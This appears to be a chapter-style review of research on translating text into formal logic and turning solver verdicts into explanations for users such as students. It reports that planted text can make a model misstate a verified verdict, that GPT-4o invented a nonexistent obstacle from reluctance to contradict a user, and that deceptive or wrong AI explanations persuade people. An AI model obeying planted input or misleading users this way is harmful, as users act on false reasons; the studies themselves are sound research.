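A certificate of fidelity would have to prove that a text and a formula mean the same thing. Such a proof requires a formal description of both meanings, and ordinary text doesn't come with one. Someone could write one for the text, but that would be another translation and would need its own certificate.

The text and formula alone may not be enough to tell whether a translation is right. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theorem about vector spaces from a textbook that says earlier that its scalars may be real or complex numbers. A Lean version that covers only complex numbers is wrong for that book, but would be right for a book that used only complex numbers. A well-known collection of translations included this version as correct, and experts other than its creators later fixed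 it.

The researchers also took 85 pairs of text and formula and removed the surrounding passages needed to judge whether the formula translated the text correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, recognized only 28.2% of the time that the remaining material was insufficient. When the researchers stated the missing assumptions, using one context that made the translation right and another that made it wrong, Astra judged both correctly 96.9% of the time.

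A solver can still prove narrower claims, such as that two formulas are equivalent. If staff write down 50 cases and their correct outcomes, the solver can also prove that a formula gives those outcomes, though the formula may be wrong in other cases. People could also grade a random sample of translations to get a statistical guarantee, which would be only as reliable as their grading.

How much people have to check depends on the subject. In machine-checked mathematics, they can read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, and leave a proof of millions of lines to the checker. In a university's rule book, every rule is a premise, so they have to compare every formula with the text. The university could instead make the formulas its official rules and treat the rule book as a summary. The formulas then couldn't misstate the rules, but they might not be the rules the university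 wanted, and a student who read only the summary could still misunderstand the rules.

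## Turning a proof into an explanation people can use

When a solver finds that Algorithms is closed, it returns "unsatisfiable" and perhaps the labels R1 and R2. Something still has to turn this output into a sentence for the student, and the certificate covers only the formulas, not that sentence. A checker could accept every line of the refutation even if the website showed the student that the course was open.

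### Reporting the verdict

In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) studied this last step separately. They gave five open models (8 to 20 billion parameters) a formula and a solver's verdict on whether it could be true, and had the models report the conclusion. With neutral instructions, four of the models never contradicted the verdict, and Llama 3.1 8B contradicted it in 4 of 240 cases. But text planted in a model's input can make it report the opposite of a verified verdict. Warning the model about such text makes these errors rarer but does not eliminate them.

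The remedy is to print the verdict with an ordinary program instead of a language model. The program always turns "unsatisfiable" into "You can't take Algorithms in semester 2". Huang and Deng prove that this eliminates reporting errors whenever the verdict alone determines the answer. But a student who asks "why" also wants the reasons, which are harder to report than a yes or no because the text can omit one, add one or change what one means.

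### Fixed templates

The simplest way to put reasons into words is to write a template for each kind of rule. For a prerequisite, the template could be "You can't take ___ without first taking ___", and a program would fill in the blanks. The result is as accurate as the template, but it can sound stiff, and a list of ten such sentences doesn't show how the reasons fit together.

In *Symbolic Informalization*, Ranta (2026) answers three common objections to rule-based text: it is rigid, the tools are hard to build, and every formal language needs its own tools. Ranta's program, Informath, translates statements from Lean and two other proof systems into one shared formal language. A common grammar then produces English, French, German or Swedish, and handles details such as "is even" for one number and "are even" for two. One statement about odd numbers ends, in English, "Then ab + bc is even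 for all integers b." Ranta concedes that fluency is still a research problem. In earlier systems, the text tended to get harder to read as proofs grew more complex.

Language models write more fluently. According to *AIProver* (2026), they turn formulas into text far more reliably than text into formulas, because a formal statement already contains every condition, so the model doesn't have to guess. Their mistakes are mostly omissions and paraphrases that change the meaning, which a reviewer can catch by comparing the text with the formula. In *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025), a model handles long proofs by putting each step into words and then summarizing the steps along the structure of the proof.

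### A graph of reasons

Lera-Leri and colleagues combine templates with a language model in a system called LLMxMIP. (MIP stands for mixed-integer programming, a way to find the best solution when some quantities must be whole numbers.) In their degree planner, the best plan is the one that comes closest to the skills required for the student's chosen job. The system explains a plan in five steps:

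1. It turns the question into a requirement. "Why is Programming Fundamentals not planned at semester 4?" becomes the requirement that the subject be in semester 4.
2. It adds this to the university's rules, together with a requirement that the new plan be at least as good as the original.
3. A solver looks for a minimal conflict among all these requirements.
4. A program words each rule in the conflict with a template and links any two rules that share a variable, such as whether a certain subject is in a certain semester. The result is the "graph of reasons".
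5. GPT-4o receives the graph as text, along with the question and the plan, and writes the explanation.

The solver found eight rules that together prevent a student from taking Programming Fundamentals in semester 4. The degree has six semesters and starts in autumn, so semester 4 is in spring. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, runs only in autumn, and requires either Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming. Both of those run only in spring and require Programming Fundamentals. A student who took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4 would have to wait until semester 6 to take either of them, and Operating Systems Programming would not run again until semester 7, after the degree ends. The eighth rule is that nobody can take a subject twice. Without it, the student could take Programming Fundamentals in semester 2 and again in semester 4.

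GPT-4o mentioned only three of these eight rules when it received them as a plain list, but all eight with the graph. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the graph-based explanation as free of mistakes, but it wrongly implies that students need both Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming before Operating Systems Programming, when either is enough. A student who believed this might take an unnecessary elective.

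The researchers compared the two prompts on degree plans and on project schedules, where the goal is to finish a set of activities as early as possible. The figures are averages over 65 pairs of explanations for each problem.

| | Degree planning: graph | Degree planning: list | Project scheduling: graph | Project scheduling: list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons mentioned | 84% | 64% | 85% | 69% |
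| Words | 82 | 62 | 107 | 85 |
| Years of schooling needed (Gunning Fog) | 20.8 | 20.9 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The graph made little difference for conflicts with fewer than five reasons, since GPT-4o could cover those from a list. This may be why TRACE-CS works without one. The gain from the graph was about 30% for conflicts with five to ten reasons and about 20% for larger ones.

Even with the graph, GPT-4o left out about one reason in six. In a minimal conflict every rule is necessary, so an explanation that omits one is no longer valid in the strict sense. Some omissions do no harm, such as leaving out the rule that nobody takes a subject twice, which readers already assume. But if the text doesn't mention that Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, the student can't see why she couldn't skip it. The percentages also don't count false additions or changes of meaning, such as the "either"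 that became "both". A website could guard against all these errors by printing the template sentences below the model's text.

The solver helps most when the alternative a student asks about causes no conflict. GPT-4o by itself had invented an obstacle to taking Programming Fundamentals in semester 3, an error that Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute to language models' reluctance to contradict a user. In LLMxMIP, the solver finds no conflict, because the student can take Programming Techniques in semester 4 and Operating Systems Programming in semester 5. The system reports that the alternative is just as good, and it can also produce the new plan.

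Finding a conflict took about a hundredth of a second for most degree plans. For project schedules, the median was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to compute the schedule. The researchers have not yet tested the explanations on students.

### Templates and language models with real users

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, tested the two kinds of narration on people. They had 131 participants plan a family's afternoon, with 19 possible goals, each worth points, and 224 minimal conflicts among the goals. One group picked questions from a menu and got template answers. The other could type their own questions or choose suggested ones, and GPT-4.1-mini put the solver's results into words.

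After up to 15 minutes, the template group averaged 20.5 points out of 27 and the language-model group 20.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group rated its explanations as more helpful, and its members who asked more questions tended to score higher, which was not true of the template group. The model correctly interpreted 91 of the 100 typed or suggested questions that the researchers checked. They did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were correct, so people may have preferred text that was less accurate.

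Other comparisons disagree about whether templates or language models produce better explanations. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) cites a study in which people found a language model's explanations of a robot's behavior less understandable and less trustworthy than templates. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), language models acting as judges rated model-written explanations above templates. According to the paper's full title, however, the model-written explanations "do not yet suffice" for teaching people.

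### True statements that mislead

A sentence can report exactly what a solver proved and still mislead the reader. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checker whose only evidence is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. From this, a solver can prove that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will go up 10%, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. Most readers will conclude that other countries might face the increase, but there is no evidence for that.

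The same fact also entails that a tariff increase for France is "possible", which suggests that it might not happen. It even entails "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%", which suggests that a decrease would prevent the increase, because people often hear "if" as "if and only if".

The timetable has the same problem. "You can't take Algorithms in semester 2 if you don't take Data Structures in semester 1" is a correct reading of R1, but many students would wrongly infer from it that taking Data Structures is enough. The website could prevent this mistake by adding that Algorithms also clashes with the lab.

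The best reply to Chan and colleagues is that a system can show its reasons. A user who sees that the only premise concerns France won't expect tariffs on Spain. Chan and colleagues answer that many users won't read a derivation or won't notice what is misleading about it, and that users who ask a language model to read it for them are relying on the model again. Showing the reasons seems to be enough for an explanation with two short premises, but Chan and colleagues are probably right about a proof with hundreds of steps.

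They propose that a language model list the conclusions people are likely to draw from a claim, and that a solver check each one. The claim would lose points for every conclusion that doesn't follow. They have not tested this method, and it would penalize an accurate report in one of their own examples. People who hear that the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates reasonably infer that it may not, but that doesn't follow logically.

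### Whether people understand formal reasons

Showing people the formulas themselves doesn't work well. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether a set of formal rules would keep a player safe and able to finish a task in a game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve whatever rules they saw, so they did better on good rules than on bad ones. This is a poor sign for any plan that relies on people to check formulas by reading them.

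People may do better when they can experiment with a proof. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to translate written proofs into Lean, step by step, and linked each sentence to the matching code. One theorem is that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x above 2. A reader can set x to 2, see that the result is 3, which is prime, and find the steps of the proof that fail. Clicking on a statement shows which earlier steps it depends on.

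Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems with this tool and another pair with a written proof and the Gemini chatbot. They then answered questions from memory, and a grader who didn't know which method they had used scored the answers from 0 to 3. Scores averaged 2.59 with the tool and 1.67 with the written proof and chatbot. An instructor also preferred the proof descriptions that students wrote after using the tool, in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. The students were equally good at putting scrambled proof steps in order after either method.

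The study was small, and the proofs were short and algebraic. A language model helped produce the links between steps, and 19 of the 22 links were right in the proof the researchers checked. But the advantage over a chatbot is large enough to take seriously. A similar tool for the timetable could let a student switch off R2 and see that Algorithms stays closed because of the lab.

### Short and full explanations

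People usually say they prefer short explanations. In a study in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants read two explanations of why a scheduler had chosen certain meeting times, the shorter of which cited two people's preferences. When the longer one cited three, 64% found the shorter one easier to understand, and when it cited four, 81% did. The study measured only which explanation seemed easier, not how well participants understood either one.

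The number of steps matters less if the steps are hard. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) describes a small study of proofs about definitions. In one task, 60% of participants found a condensed proof easier and 10% preferred the detailed one. In another, participants found the detailed proof easier because its statements and inferences were simpler.

These preferences favor minimal explanations, but they also favor explanations that omit necessary reasons. The incomplete degree-plan explanations were about 20 words shorter than the fuller ones.

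### Whether wrong explanations persuade people

Fluent text gives little protection to a reader who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer two-choice questions on physics, probability and logic, then discuss some of them with a language model that had been told which answer to argue for. When participants never learned the correct answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right model 67%.

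The questions were deliberately hard. An earlier group had answered only 47% of them correctly, so participants had little knowledge to check the model's arguments against. Many people who ask for an explanation also have little knowledge to check it against. For example, the student who believes the reply about the credit cap finds out whether it was right only after she has dropped another course and tried to enroll.

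In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested which kinds of explanation help people spot wrong answers. High school graduates judged a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's other figures.

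| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. That seems too strong, because both increased acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. Each acceptance rate is based on at most 100 judgments, so differences of five or six points could be chance. Still, neither kind of text helped people reject wrong answers. Arguments on both sides worked best for that, and a website could easily provide them.

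Two other studies found similar patterns. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a harm that outlasted the conversation: in its experiment, people given incorrect explanations of architectural styles later did worse at identifying them on their own.

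People do notice some bad reasoning. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, showed 1,192 people true and false statements, each with an AI's verdict of "true" or "false". About half also saw reasons for the verdict, written by GPT-3, a much older model. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, but they were less convincing when the reasons didn't support the conclusion. A program that repairs an explanation only until its logic is valid could therefore make a false explanation, such as the reply about the credit cap, more persuasive.
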